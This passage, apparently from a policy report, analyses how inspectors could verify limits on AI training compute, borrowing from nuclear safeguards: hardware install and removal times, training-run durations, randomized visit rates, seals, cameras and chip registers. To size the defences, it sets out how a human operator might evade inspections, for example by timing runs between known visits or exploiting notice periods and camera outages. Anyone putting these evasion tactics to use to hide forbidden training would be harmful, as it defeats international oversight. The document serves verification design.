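The two-hour rule would suit data centers well. Technicians could switch off a thousand extra servers within two hours, but they would struggle to disconnect them and truck them off the site in that time. Inspectors could keep photographs of the rack layout under seal in the building, as they do with photographs of cascade piping. Data center operators also have secrets to protect, such as network designs and model weights, so they would probably ask for similar limits on the number of visits and the areas open to inspectors.

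A data center operator could also use the maintenance excuse, announcing an upgrade to explain trucks, crates and disconnected sensors. An agreement could give inspectors the right to enter during any announced upgrade, or require cameras to keep running while it takes place. Broken instruments pose a similar problem, because an outage longer than the exposure window could hide an entire violation.

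A centrifuge operator already has the machines and needs only new pipe connections and some cylinders, whereas the data center operator in the earlier example has to bring in 8,000 accelerators and take them away again. Inspectors could therefore watch the entrances and loading docks. Re-piping is more like training a forbidden model on declared accelerators, perhaps after changing some network cables, and cameras at the entrance would not help against that.

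Inspectors may also have more time at a data center than at an enrichment plant. Once the re-piped unit is running, it yields enough uranium for a bomb about every two days, so by the time inspectors visit two weeks later, it has produced enough for several bombs. A training run, by contrast, produces its finished model only at the end, so inspectors who arrive halfway through would find the added hardware and a partly trained model. The operator might already have copied that model elsewhere, but would need another large cluster to finish training it.

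Enrichment also leaves physical traces. When workers open a pipe, escaping uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride gas and fine particles of a uranium compound. Goldston and colleagues propose detecting the gas with lasers, which could reveal the re-piping before the plant produced any bomb-grade uranium. The particles settle on surfaces, where inspectors collect them with swipes, and a laboratory can test them for highly enriched uranium. They can remain after the operator has restored every pipe, whereas an empty rack carries no comparable residue of the computation done in it.

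## How long it takes to install accelerators, train a model and remove them

For a temporary hardware change at a data center, the closest counterpart of conversion time is the time from the first delivery of accelerators to the end of training. Inspectors can stop the run only within that time. The exposure window is slightly longer because it also includes removal. An inspector who arrives during removal can still prove that the operator added undeclared hardware, but the model will already be trained.

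Data center operators and their suppliers have given figures for how long installation and removal take. None of them was rushing to finish between two inspections, so their figures are only a rough guide to how fast a cheating operator could work.

### Filling a hall that already has power and cooling

The fastest large installation with published dates is the Colossus cluster, which xAI built in Memphis in 2024. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the accelerators and the network, stated that the building and the computer together took 122 days to build and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* corrects some people's mistaken belief that the whole project took 19 days.

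Colossus had 100,000 accelerators, but NVIDIA does not say how many were running on day 19, and xAI may have started training on only some of them. If all were in place by then, the crews installed more than 5,000 a day. At that rate, they could have installed the 8,000 accelerators in the earlier example in under two days. This is a best case, based on a press release promoting NVIDIA's network equipment.

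CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, took longer at a Texas site for OpenAI. Only a few racks had arrived as of November 2025, and by the end of December the site had more than 16,000 accelerators, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). The installation therefore took one to two months, or two to four weeks per 8,000 accelerators. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centers using satellite images and permits, assumes three months for installing servers in the last five buildings of one very large campus.

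Factories can do much of the work in advance. NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* reports that Dell can build a rack, test it, ship it, test it again at the customer's site and hand it over within 24 hours. Each rack of this type holds 72 accelerators, so 8,000 accelerators would fill about 111 racks. Dell's 24-hour claim is for a single rack, and technicians still have to connect the racks into one cluster.

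That network requires a lot of equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites a reference design for 8,192 accelerators in which 256 switches near the servers connect to 36 central switches. Once the network is installed, technicians have to find the faulty parts, which often means unplugging and reseating optical connectors or cleaning dust off fiber cables. An operator could save days by installing the switches and cables months ahead, but inspectors on a routine visit would then find a training network for 10,000 accelerators in a building with 2,000.

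Supercomputing centers have also moved whole machines within days when the destination was ready. The US research computing center NERSC moved its Edison supercomputer from Oakland to a new building in Berkeley in a week, according to insideHPC's *Time-lapse Video* (2016). In an earlier move, NERSC had several machines running again in less than a week, after more than a year of planning and months of construction (NERSC, 2000).

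### Building the power and cooling first

An operator without spare capacity needs months to install accelerators. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, which was exceptionally fast and was helped by starting with a former appliance factory. Doubling the cluster to 200,000 accelerators took another 92 days, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reports that construction at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024 and the first two buildings went live just over a year later.

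A room with enough spare power may still need rebuilding before it can hold new machines. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory retired its Titan supercomputer in August 2019, it expected to spend until spring 2021 preparing the same room for Titan's successor. *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020), published by the laboratory's computing facility (OLCF), lists the work: a new overhead electrical system, new cooling pipes and a stronger floor. An operator who wanted to put liquid-cooled racks in a hall built for air-cooled servers would face similar work.

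Prefabrication may shorten this stage. Amazon's Project Houdini would deliver parts of data halls as trailer-sized modules, with racks, power distribution and cabling already inside. Channel IAM, a news site, reports that Amazon hopes to start installing servers after two to three weeks instead of about 15. But a module weighing 20,000 pounds is hard to bring in unnoticed.

A cheating operator could also build the capacity openly, declare it as room for future growth and leave the racks empty. Construction would then give inspectors no warning of the violation, so at any site with enough unused power and cooling, they would have to measure how long a violation would take from the first delivery of accelerators.

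### The training run

The length of the run follows from the formula for total FLOP given at the beginning, rearranged to give days:

days = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)

Utilization is the share of theoretical speed that the run achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At 40 per cent utilization and about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, 10,000 H100s perform 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day and take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The table uses the same assumptions for the declared 2,000 accelerators, the enlarged cluster of 10,000 and a cluster of 100,000.

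| Total FLOP | 2,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 14 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 145 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 4 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 40 years | 8 years | 289 days |

The time needed to break the limit depends heavily on where a treaty sets it, and current proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues propose 10²⁴, which the operator in the example could reach in two weeks with its 2,000 declared accelerators and no extra hardware. Under a limit of 10²⁶, the run would take more than nine months even with 8,000 accelerators added. To finish in a month, the operator would need 100,000 accelerators, about a tenth of the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for worldwide. A temporary change on the scale of the example is therefore most useful for cheating when the limit is around 10²⁵.

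Training times for real models fall in the same range. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The cluster of 10,000 accelerators would take about 12 days to train the first and 14 days to train the second. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. By the formula, Meta's cluster would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

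At the same failure rate, a run on 10,000 accelerators would stop about 137 times in 29 days. If each stop delayed the run by half an hour, it would take almost three days longer, unless the 40 per cent already included such losses. The operator would also need technicians and spare parts on site throughout, so more people could later talk to inspectors.

Training with 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilization, as in Scher and colleagues' worked example, would shorten the 29 days to 12. An inspecting body planning for the worst case would have to assume 12 days if it believed the operator could train well at that precision.

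### Taking the hardware out again

Removal times vary so much that they seem to depend mainly on how hard the owner tries. According to OLCF, a contractor spent three days draining Titan's refrigerant, and eight workers then took 23 days to remove its 200 cabinets and related equipment. The load weighed 430,000 pounds and filled 15 trucks. The removal took less than one worker-day per cabinet, so a crew of 40 might have finished in five days if the doors and the loading dock could handle the traffic. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had no such urgency, planned to spend the first few months of 2020 dismantling the 96 racks of its Sequoia machine, as HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020) reports.

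In December 2022, Elon Musk wanted Twitter's servers out of a data center in Sacramento, and a manager told him that the move would take six to nine months. Musk, his relatives and staff from his other companies started it themselves over Christmas and moved more than 700 racks in three days, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023), which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography. The racks weighed about 2,500 pounds each. Twitter then suffered failures because it still needed the servers, and Musk later called the shutdown a mistake. An operator who has finished a secret training run would not have this problem, because it no longer needs the added servers.

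The 1,000 servers in the example would fill 125 to 250 racks at four to eight servers per rack, far fewer than Musk's team moved. The operator would probably work more carefully than that team did, since the accelerators are valuable and the hall has to match the declaration afterwards.

### A window of 42 days

In the example used for the visit schedules discussed later, the operator takes 7 days to install the 8,000 accelerators, 29 days to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on all 10,000, and 6 days to remove the added hardware. The model is finished on day 36, and the exposure window is 42 days, including 13 days of changeover.

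The 29 days for training come from the formula, but the 7 days for installation and 6 days for removal are assumptions. The installation time is slower than the Colossus crews' pace, if they had all 100,000 accelerators running by day 19, but two to four times as fast as CoreWeave's. It is plausible only for an operator with a prepared hall, tested servers and a practiced crew. The removal time is easier to defend, because Musk's helpers moved several times as many racks in half that time.

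A less capable operator might take 19 days to install the hardware and 26 to remove it, as long as the Colossus and Titan crews took for much larger machines. That operator would need a window of 74 days. An operator who trained with 8-bit numbers and removed the hardware in three days would need only 22 days. The window would also be shorter if the operator started training on the first racks while technicians were still connecting the others.

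The example also assumes that the 2,000 declared accelerators join the training run, so for a month they could not do their permitted work of running existing models. If the operator kept them on that work to avoid customer complaints, the 8,000 added accelerators would need 36 days for the same run, and the window would grow to 49 days.

### Faster chips and better algorithms

The 42-day figure will soon be out of date, because newer accelerators perform more operations per second and so shorten the run. Better algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed for a model of a given ability, but they do not change how long a cluster takes to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

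The rate of this improvement is hard to measure, so the table uses three illustrative rates for a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The last column also assumes that the operator fills the same racks, at the same power, with new accelerators, and that performance per watt rises 1.6-fold a year, the estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Installation and removal still take 13 days in total.

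| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Window after one year | Window after two years | After two years, with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 days | 42 days | 24 days |
| 2-fold | 27 days | 20 days | 16 days |
| 3-fold | 23 days | 16 days | 14 days |
| 10-fold | 16 days | 13 days | 13 days |

At the higher rates, training soon takes up only a small part of the window, and the rest is spent installing and removing accelerators. A visit schedule based on the 42 days would be out of date within a year or two, so the treaty would need a procedure for revising the schedule without renegotiation.

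Moving hardware also becomes less worthwhile as the run gets shorter. Below about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the 2,000 declared accelerators would finish sooner than the enlarged cluster, including the week to install the extra accelerators and the six days to remove them. If algorithms improved tenfold, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fall below that point. The operator could then train it on declared hardware in about two weeks, and counting chips would no longer help.

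### Why there is no significant quantity for computation

The IAEA can plan its visits around a significant quantity because physics determines roughly how much material a bomb needs. Cochran disputes the agency's amounts, but only by a factor of eight, whereas the limits in the AI proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They recommend a low limit because they think setting it too high would do much more harm than setting it too low.

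More research might narrow that range, but the number would keep falling as algorithms improved, whereas a given bomb design always needs the same amount of plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that agreements may later have to cover further training of finished models or the computation used to run models. A limit on the main training run would count neither. AI training also has no obvious equivalent of a critical mass, so a model slightly under the limit may be nearly as capable as one that exceeds it.

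A figure for each site would be too generous if operators can divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could jointly carry out a large run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. In the example, two sites could each add 4,000 accelerators, and inspectors who assessed each site separately would underestimate the size of the run.

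Inspectors still need a number to plan with, and they could express it in chip-hours (one accelerator working for one hour). Scher and Thiergart propose that data centers account for what their chips do and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. At 40 per cent utilization, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has almost 88 million chip-hours a year, so an unexplained 8 per cent would be enough for the run. This calculation covers only the accelerators that inspectors know about. The 8,000 in the example would add 5.6 million chip-hours in 29 days without appearing in the accounts.

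## How often inspectors must visit to catch a temporary change

To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the 42-day hardware change worked out above, inspectors would have to visit the data center about 20 times a year, on days the operator cannot predict. If they came four times a year on dates the operator knew, they would have no chance. Both figures assume that inspectors search every rack and storeroom, so that any visit during the exposure window finds the added accelerators.

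### Known dates and random dates

Quarterly visits are 91 days apart, so an operator who knows the dates can make and reverse the change between two visits with seven weeks to spare and no chance of detection.

Suppose inspectors keep the 91-day interval but the operator has to choose a day to start the change without knowing the visit dates. For 42 of the 91 possible starting days, a visit falls within the exposure window, so the chance of detection is about 46 per cent. Keeping the dates secret works only once, because after one visit an operator who knows the interval can work out all the later dates.

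A patient operator can also get around inspections held on one random day each quarter. If inspectors come on day 20, they won't return before the next quarter begins 71 days later. Any visit in the first 49 days of a quarter leaves at least 42 days without an inspection. That happens in slightly more than half of all quarters, so the operator would rarely have to wait long.

To give nothing away, inspectors have to make a visit equally likely on every day, whatever has happened before. If they make r visits a day on average, the chance that nobody comes on a given day is 1 − r. The chance that nobody comes for 42 days is (1 − r)⁴², which is very close to exp(−r × 42). Therefore:

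probability of detection = 1 − exp(−r × 42)

For four visits a year, r is 4/365 and the probability of catching the change is about 37 per cent. This is lower than the 46 per cent for evenly spaced visits on unknown dates, because random visits sometimes fall close together and a second visit in the same exposure window adds nothing. But the operator cannot use past visits to predict the next one, since inspectors are as likely to return the next morning as on any other day.

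| Average visits a year | Detection within the 42-day window | Detection before training ends on day 36 | Detection within a 14-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 33% | 14% |
| 6 | 50% | 45% | 21% |
| 12 | 75% | 69% | 37% |
| 20 | 90% | 86% | 54% |
| 40 | 99% | 98% | 78% |
| 60 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |

At 20 visits a year, inspectors have an 86 per cent chance of arriving while they can still stop the run. In another 4 per cent of cases, they first arrive during the six days of removal, when they can prove the violation but the operator already has the model. They have only a 69 per cent chance of arriving before training is half finished. Raising the chance of arriving before training ends to 90 per cent would take 23 or 24 visits a year, and inspectors would still sometimes arrive late in the run.

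For a 90 per cent chance of detection, the number of visits needed each year is about 840 divided by the length of the window in days. Inspectors would need 11 visits a year for the slower operator described earlier, whose window is 74 days, and 38 for the fastest, whose window is 22 days. If better algorithms and newer chips shortened the window to 14 days, which could happen within two years on the assumptions used earlier, inspectors would need 60 visits a year.

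Sixty visits a year is more than one a week, and at that point it may be simpler to station inspectors at the site. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. For AI, the paper recommends relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backup, but it does not suggest how often inspectors should visit.

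Inspectors could also overlook the change, especially if the operator had replaced declared accelerators with newer ones in the same racks. If they had an 80 per cent chance of noticing it on each visit, the probability of detection with 20 visits would fall from 90 to 84 per cent, the same as with 16 visits by inspectors who never missed it. They would need 25 visits to get back to 90 per cent.

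### Splitting a run between known visits

An operator who knows the dates of monthly visits can still make a change that takes 42 days by training the model in several stretches between visits. Training software regularly saves the weights and everything else it needs to continue, because hardware failures often interrupt large runs. The operator can use these files to stop before a visit and resume after it.

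With visits 30 days apart, the operator spends 7 days installing the hardware and 6 removing it, which leaves 17 days for training. The 29-day run then fits into two intervals, with 17 days of training in the first and 12 in the second. The model is finished on day 49, and inspectors who come on days 30 and 60 find 2,000 accelerators both times. In general:

training days per interval = days between visits − changeover time

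| Days between known visits | Training days available per interval | Intervals needed for the run | Model finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 78 | 1 | Day 36 |
| 30 | 17 | 2 | Day 49 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | Day 75 |
| 14 | 1 | 29 | Day 400 |
| 13 | 0 | – | Never |

If the operator knows the visit dates in advance, inspections rule out all training on the added accelerators only if the interval between visits is no longer than the changeover time. In the example, the changeover takes 13 days, so inspectors would have to visit 28 times a year. A faster crew would require more frequent visits. If it could remove the hardware in three days, the changeover would take ten days, and the operator could train for three days between visits 13 days apart.

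Visits somewhat further apart might be enough in practice. At 14-day intervals, the operator would have to bring in and remove 1,000 servers 29 times to train a single model. Each move would risk damaging equipment and give drivers and technicians another chance to notice something odd. At 21-day intervals, four moves would be enough, which a determined state might accept.

If visits are random, splitting the run makes detection more likely because the operator must install and remove the hardware for each part. A run in two parts exposes the hardware for 55 days, which raises the probability of detection at 20 visits a year from 90 to 95 per cent. A run in four parts exposes it for 81 days and raises the probability to almost 99 per cent.

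Splitting the work between two sites is also risky for the operator if inspectors visit each site independently at this rate. If the exposure window were still 42 days at both sites, the operator would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection at each site and a 1 per cent chance of escaping at both.

### How much warning the operator can have

The probabilities so far assume that inspectors arrive without warning. If the operator learns of a visit in advance, technicians can start removing servers immediately. Inspectors will still find some of the added hardware if removing it takes longer than the notice period. Otherwise, they will find the data center in its declared state, no matter how often they visit.

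If the crew installs and removes servers at a steady pace, a short notice time helps the operator only near the beginning and end of the exposure window, when few added servers are in the building. The table shows the effect at 20 visits a year.

| Notice time | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90% |
| 1 day | 89% |
| 3 days | 86% |
| 5 days | 82% |
| 6 days or more | 0% |

With five days' notice, the crew would have removed five sixths of the servers by the time inspectors entered, but more than 160 would remain. With six days' notice, the crew could remove them all. The operator could then bring the servers back after the visit and resume training, so the inspectors would delay the run without discovering it.

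An agreement should therefore base the notice time on how fast a crew could clear the hall in an emergency, which may take far less than six days. A crew working at the pace of Elon Musk's helpers in Sacramento could remove the added racks in roughly half a day to a day, so even a day's notice could defeat the inspection. Under the two-hour limit used at enrichment plants, most of the racks would still be in place when inspectors arrived.

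Notice time ends when inspectors enter the equipment hall, so an hour spent checking papers at the gate counts toward it. The crew may not need to get the servers off the site in that time if the site has a storeroom or a parked truck that the inspectors have no right to open.

### An operator who watches the inspectors

An inspection game is a mathematical model of inspectors who can make only a limited number of visits and an operator who may break the rules. Each side chooses a plan, knowing that the other is doing the same. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in accounting and environmental surveillance.

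The earliest known game about inspections over time is in Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). The inspector distributes a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) explains that the operator violates the agreement in at most one period and can count the visits so far. The game closely matches a temporary hardware change because inspectors catch the violation only if they visit in the period when it happens.

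The simplest case has two periods, say of 42 days each, and one visit. Suppose the operator gains one point for an undetected violation, loses one if caught and gets nothing for complying. If the operator has to choose the period in advance, inspectors can toss a coin to decide when to visit, and the operator's expected gain is zero. If the operator can wait to see whether inspectors come in the first period, a visit then makes it safe to cheat in the second. Inspectors should therefore visit in the first period with a probability of only one third, according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020).

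Against this plan, the operator can expect to gain a third of a point in either of two ways. It can break the rules immediately, which succeeds two times in three and fails one time in three. Or it can wait, then break the rules in the second period if the visit has already taken place and comply otherwise. Being able to react to visits therefore raises the expected gain from zero to a third of a point. Avenhaus and Krieger also show that the advantage persists in larger games. As long as there are fewer visits than periods, no inspection plan fully deters an operator who can count the visits.

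If an agreement gives inspectors a fixed annual quota, the operator knows after the last visit that no more routine visits will come that year. With four visits spread at random over a year, there is a 61 per cent chance that the last one falls at least 42 days before the year ends. The operator can install temporary servers during that gap with no risk that a routine visit will find them. With a quota of 20, the chance of such a gap is 9 per cent. Inspectors can avoid the problem by fixing only the average number of visits, so that another visit is always possible.

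A violation is worth attempting for the operator if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. At a 37 per cent probability of detection, the penalty has to be at least 1.7 times the gain to deter a violation. At 90 per cent, a penalty of one ninth of the gain is enough. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from the model might value the gain so highly that neither probability of detection would deter it.

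*Recursive Inspection Games* finds that inspectors get a better result by announcing their plan, provided the operator believes they will follow it. The paper calls this inspector leadership. At a data center, inspectors could publish the average number of visits and how they will draw the dates, while keeping the dates themselves secret. The operator would then know the odds before deciding whether to cheat.

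Another group of games covers violations that last until someone finds them. The inspector wants to minimize the delay before detection, and the operator wants to maximize it. In Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (2002), the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the delay, and an inspection can miss the violation.

Avenhaus and Krieger find that, in one inspection game, evenly spaced visits are optimal against an operator who reacts to them, and inspectors lose nothing by announcing the dates. If inspectors visit once during the year and take a full inventory at the end, the visit should be at midyear. The expected delay before detection is half a year, whether the operator starts the change on the first day or right after the visit. If the operator must instead plan the whole year in advance, a suitably randomized visit date cuts the expected delay to 1/e of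 the year, about 134 days.

These results suit stolen plutonium, which stays missing, but not servers that are removed before the inspectors return. When inspectors must find a violation by a deadline, Avenhaus and Krieger call the time available the "critical time", which they trace to the IAEA's conversion time. In the data center example, the critical time is 36 days for stopping the run and 42 days for finding the hardware.

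### Checking chips that keep a record

Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run after it ended if the accelerators recorded what they had computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory and store a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would periodically pick chips at random, examine them for tampering and compare the fingerprints with the owner's training records. They would need only one snapshot from a forbidden run to expose it.

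The number of chips to inspect depends on what share of the owner's stock took part in the run. If the run lasts a year, Shavit's formula can be written as:

chips inspected per year = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − share × q)

Here p is the desired probability of detection, q is the chance that a participating chip has saved a snapshot by the time it is checked, and ln is the natural logarithm. If an owner has 100,000 H100s, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 314 of them, or about 0.3 per cent, for a year at full theoretical speed. If a participating chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors who check monthly would need to examine 771 chips a year, about 64 a month, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run.

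The interval between checks mainly determines how late inspectors learn of the run. If they checked every quarter instead of every month and examined roughly three times as many chips per visit, they would have about the same chance of finding it, but they might find it two months later. Shavit suggests that inspectors could catch a run before it is complete by setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling on a rolling basis.

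The operator also gains little by changing the pace of the run. Using fewer chips for longer makes each check less likely to include a participating chip, but the run then spans more checks. Shavit calculates that slowing the run in this way reduces the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time increases that probability, although it would make the run harder to catch with ordinary site visits.

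Shavit estimates that monitoring runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 chip inspections per inspector per year. Koopmanschap and Barten count roughly 20 million frontier chips, which by the same calculation would require about twice as many inspectors if the chips were as fast as those Shavit assumes.

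In the 42-day example, these records would help only if the operator used the 2,000 declared accelerators for training. Over 29 days, each would have a 94 per cent chance of saving at least one snapshot, so checking two or three of them in September would almost certainly reveal the run. If the operator used the declared accelerators only for permitted work, the only snapshots of the run would be on the 8,000 that had left the building. Shavit's plan therefore also requires tracking chips from the factory onward, so that inspectors can ask to see any chip wherever it is. This system would not cover chips made without the necessary security features. Shavit notes that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without those features.

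## Seals, cameras and chip registers that record what happened between visits

An operator who removes 8,000 accelerators before a visit may still leave a broken seal, footage of trucks or a gap in a chip register. Inspectors can use this evidence to detect the change even if no visit falls within the 42-day exposure window. But they can stop the run only if the records reach them before it ends.

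Nuclear inspectors call an unbroken record of this kind continuity of knowledge. For example, they might measure the plutonium in a container and seal the lid. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds; otherwise they have to measure again. Data center inspectors could likewise count every accelerator once and then rely on their records until a gap appears. The table applies this to the earlier example, with inspections in March and September.

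| Record | Days on which it captures the change | What inspectors find in September |
|---|---|---|
| Seals on empty racks | 1–7 | Broken or replaced seals |
| Cameras at loading doors | 1–7 and 37–42 | Footage of trucks and crates |
| Cameras in the halls | 1–42 | Footage of full racks |
| Counts at the entrances | 1–7 and 37–42 | 1,000 servers in, 1,000 out |
| Chip register with location checks | Before day 1 until after day 42 | 8,000 chips that stopped answering, if they were registered |

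### Seals on empty racks

A seal shows whether someone has opened a door, but it does not keep anyone out. The IAEA's traditional seal is a metal capsule that closes over the ends of a wire. Inspectors later cut the seal off and send it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks inside with a record they made before issuing it. Electronic seals use a loop of optical fiber and log the time of each opening.

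Inspectors could seal each of the 125 to 250 empty racks that the added servers would need, or use fewer seals by closing off a whole aisle or its power connections. On the next visit, they would check each seal's number and condition against their list. An electronic seal that reported immediately could alert them on day 1, five weeks before the end of training.

Racks in use are much harder to seal because technicians have to open them for repairs. At the fault rate of the American supercomputing center mentioned earlier, technicians would replace about nine of the 2,000 declared accelerators a year, in addition to making other repairs. An operator could use a repair to swap in newer accelerators. Tamper-proof enclosures around individual servers might prevent this, but Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to design and manufacture such enclosures.

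The operator might also forge a seal, reach the rack from behind or put the servers in a room that inspectors left unsealed. Technicians could also break the seals openly and claim they had to fix a leaking pipe. An agreement should therefore make it a violation to open a sealed rack without notice.

### Cameras and entrance counts

If the trucks carried as much as those that removed the Titan supercomputer, the added racks would fill roughly 10 to 20 trucks in each direction. Cameras at the loading doors would record them, and inspectors would compare the footage with the operator's list of deliveries. They could skip the hours when the doors were shut. These cameras would show crates but not their contents, so an operator could describe servers as cooling equipment. Cameras in the halls would show the racks filling up, but operators would probably object more strongly to these cameras,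 which might reveal secrets.

An operator could defeat the door cameras with just two outages of about a week each, one for delivery and one for removal. Either could pass for an ordinary fault. Hall cameras would have to fail for the whole 42 days. Inspectors can detect the added hardware by making a full count after every door camera outage, because a count after the first would find 10,000 accelerators instead of 2,000.

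The inspecting body should also own the cameras. Avellar and Grunewald warn that remote video inspections are easier to stage than visits, for example with AI-generated video.

Inspectors can also count hardware at the entrance themselves, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The factory there had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a stage that looked similar to one of the SS-20's from the outside. The Soviet Union could likewise keep up to 30 inspectors at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing missile. Monitoring lasted from July 1988 to May 2001. Inspectors checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and at Votkinsk they could have a few missile canisters opened each year.

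A missile needs a large vehicle, so the inspectors could ignore most of the traffic. A server fits in a van and a single accelerator in a bag, so inspectors at a data center would have to search many more vehicles and people. But a data center that is not expanding receives few new servers, and a thousand would stand out. Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Thirty inspectors at each of 100 data centers would make 3,000, more than ten times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. Resident teams might therefore suit a few of the largest sites, and the others could have cameras and scales at their entrances.

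### The 27 cameras that Iran had removed

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with world powers, Iran accepted cameras in places that ordinary safeguards do not cover, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts. It stopped applying these measures in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), Iran agreed to let the cameras keep running but kept the recordings in the country under seal. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months. They hoped to use the recordings to recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal.

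The record was already incomplete because an incident at the Karaj workshop in June 2021 had damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran did not allow replacement cameras there until December, and the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

*Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022) reports that the IAEA's board censured Iran on 8 June 2022 for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that all 27 cameras under the nuclear deal had to be removed, along with an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. Inspectors began taking the cameras down the next day. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 others remained because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement required them. The agency could still check declared uranium,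 but it could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making.

The IAEA said it might still manage if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. By September the gap had passed 12 weeks. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022) says that if Iran handed over the recordings, inspectors would have to go through about a year and a half of video and use extensive production records to establish a new starting figure for centrifuges. Even with complete records, the IAEA expected considerable difficulty confirming Iran's declared inventory. Outsiders generally could not tell whether groups of centrifuges added at the Natanz enrichment plant were newly made or came from storage.

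After a gap in monitoring at one data center, inspectors could recount the accelerators within days. They would then know what was in the building, but not what had been there during the gap. A gap at a chip factory would be much more damaging, because the state could have set aside an unknown number of unregistered accelerators and stored them anywhere.

An AI agreement also could not copy the limit of three to four weeks, because the fastest operator described earlier would need only 22 days for the entire change. The Iranian case also shows that a state can end monitoring for political reasons. Inspectors then know that they have lost the record, but not whether the state is hiding a violation.

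### Tracing the 8,000 accelerators

A chip register could help inspectors trace where the added accelerators came from. It would list the serial number, owner and location of every accelerator, and owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors could pick entries at random and ask to see the chips, or read serial numbers in a hall and look them up. If the state had never registered the 8,000 accelerators, checks at other sites would find nothing wrong, but inspectors who read the accelerators' serial numbers during the run would find them missing from the register.

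A register also fails if inspectors rely on labels. In the Super Micro case, the alleged scheme used a warehouse of thousands of fake servers to show auditors, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors accuse the defendants of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of real servers to Chinese buyers through a front company in Southeast Asia. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* reports that one of the three defendants was still a fugitive in March 2026. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Fortune reported after his arrest that the company said the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating.

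These are still allegations, but if they are true, a visual count can fail even for a stock larger than the 1,000 servers in the example, because it confirms only the number of boxes and the text on their labels. Inspectors could switch on a random sample and send each chip a new challenge that requires a response computed with a secret key stored inside the chip. An empty case would fail this test, and so would a cheaper chip with the wrong key.

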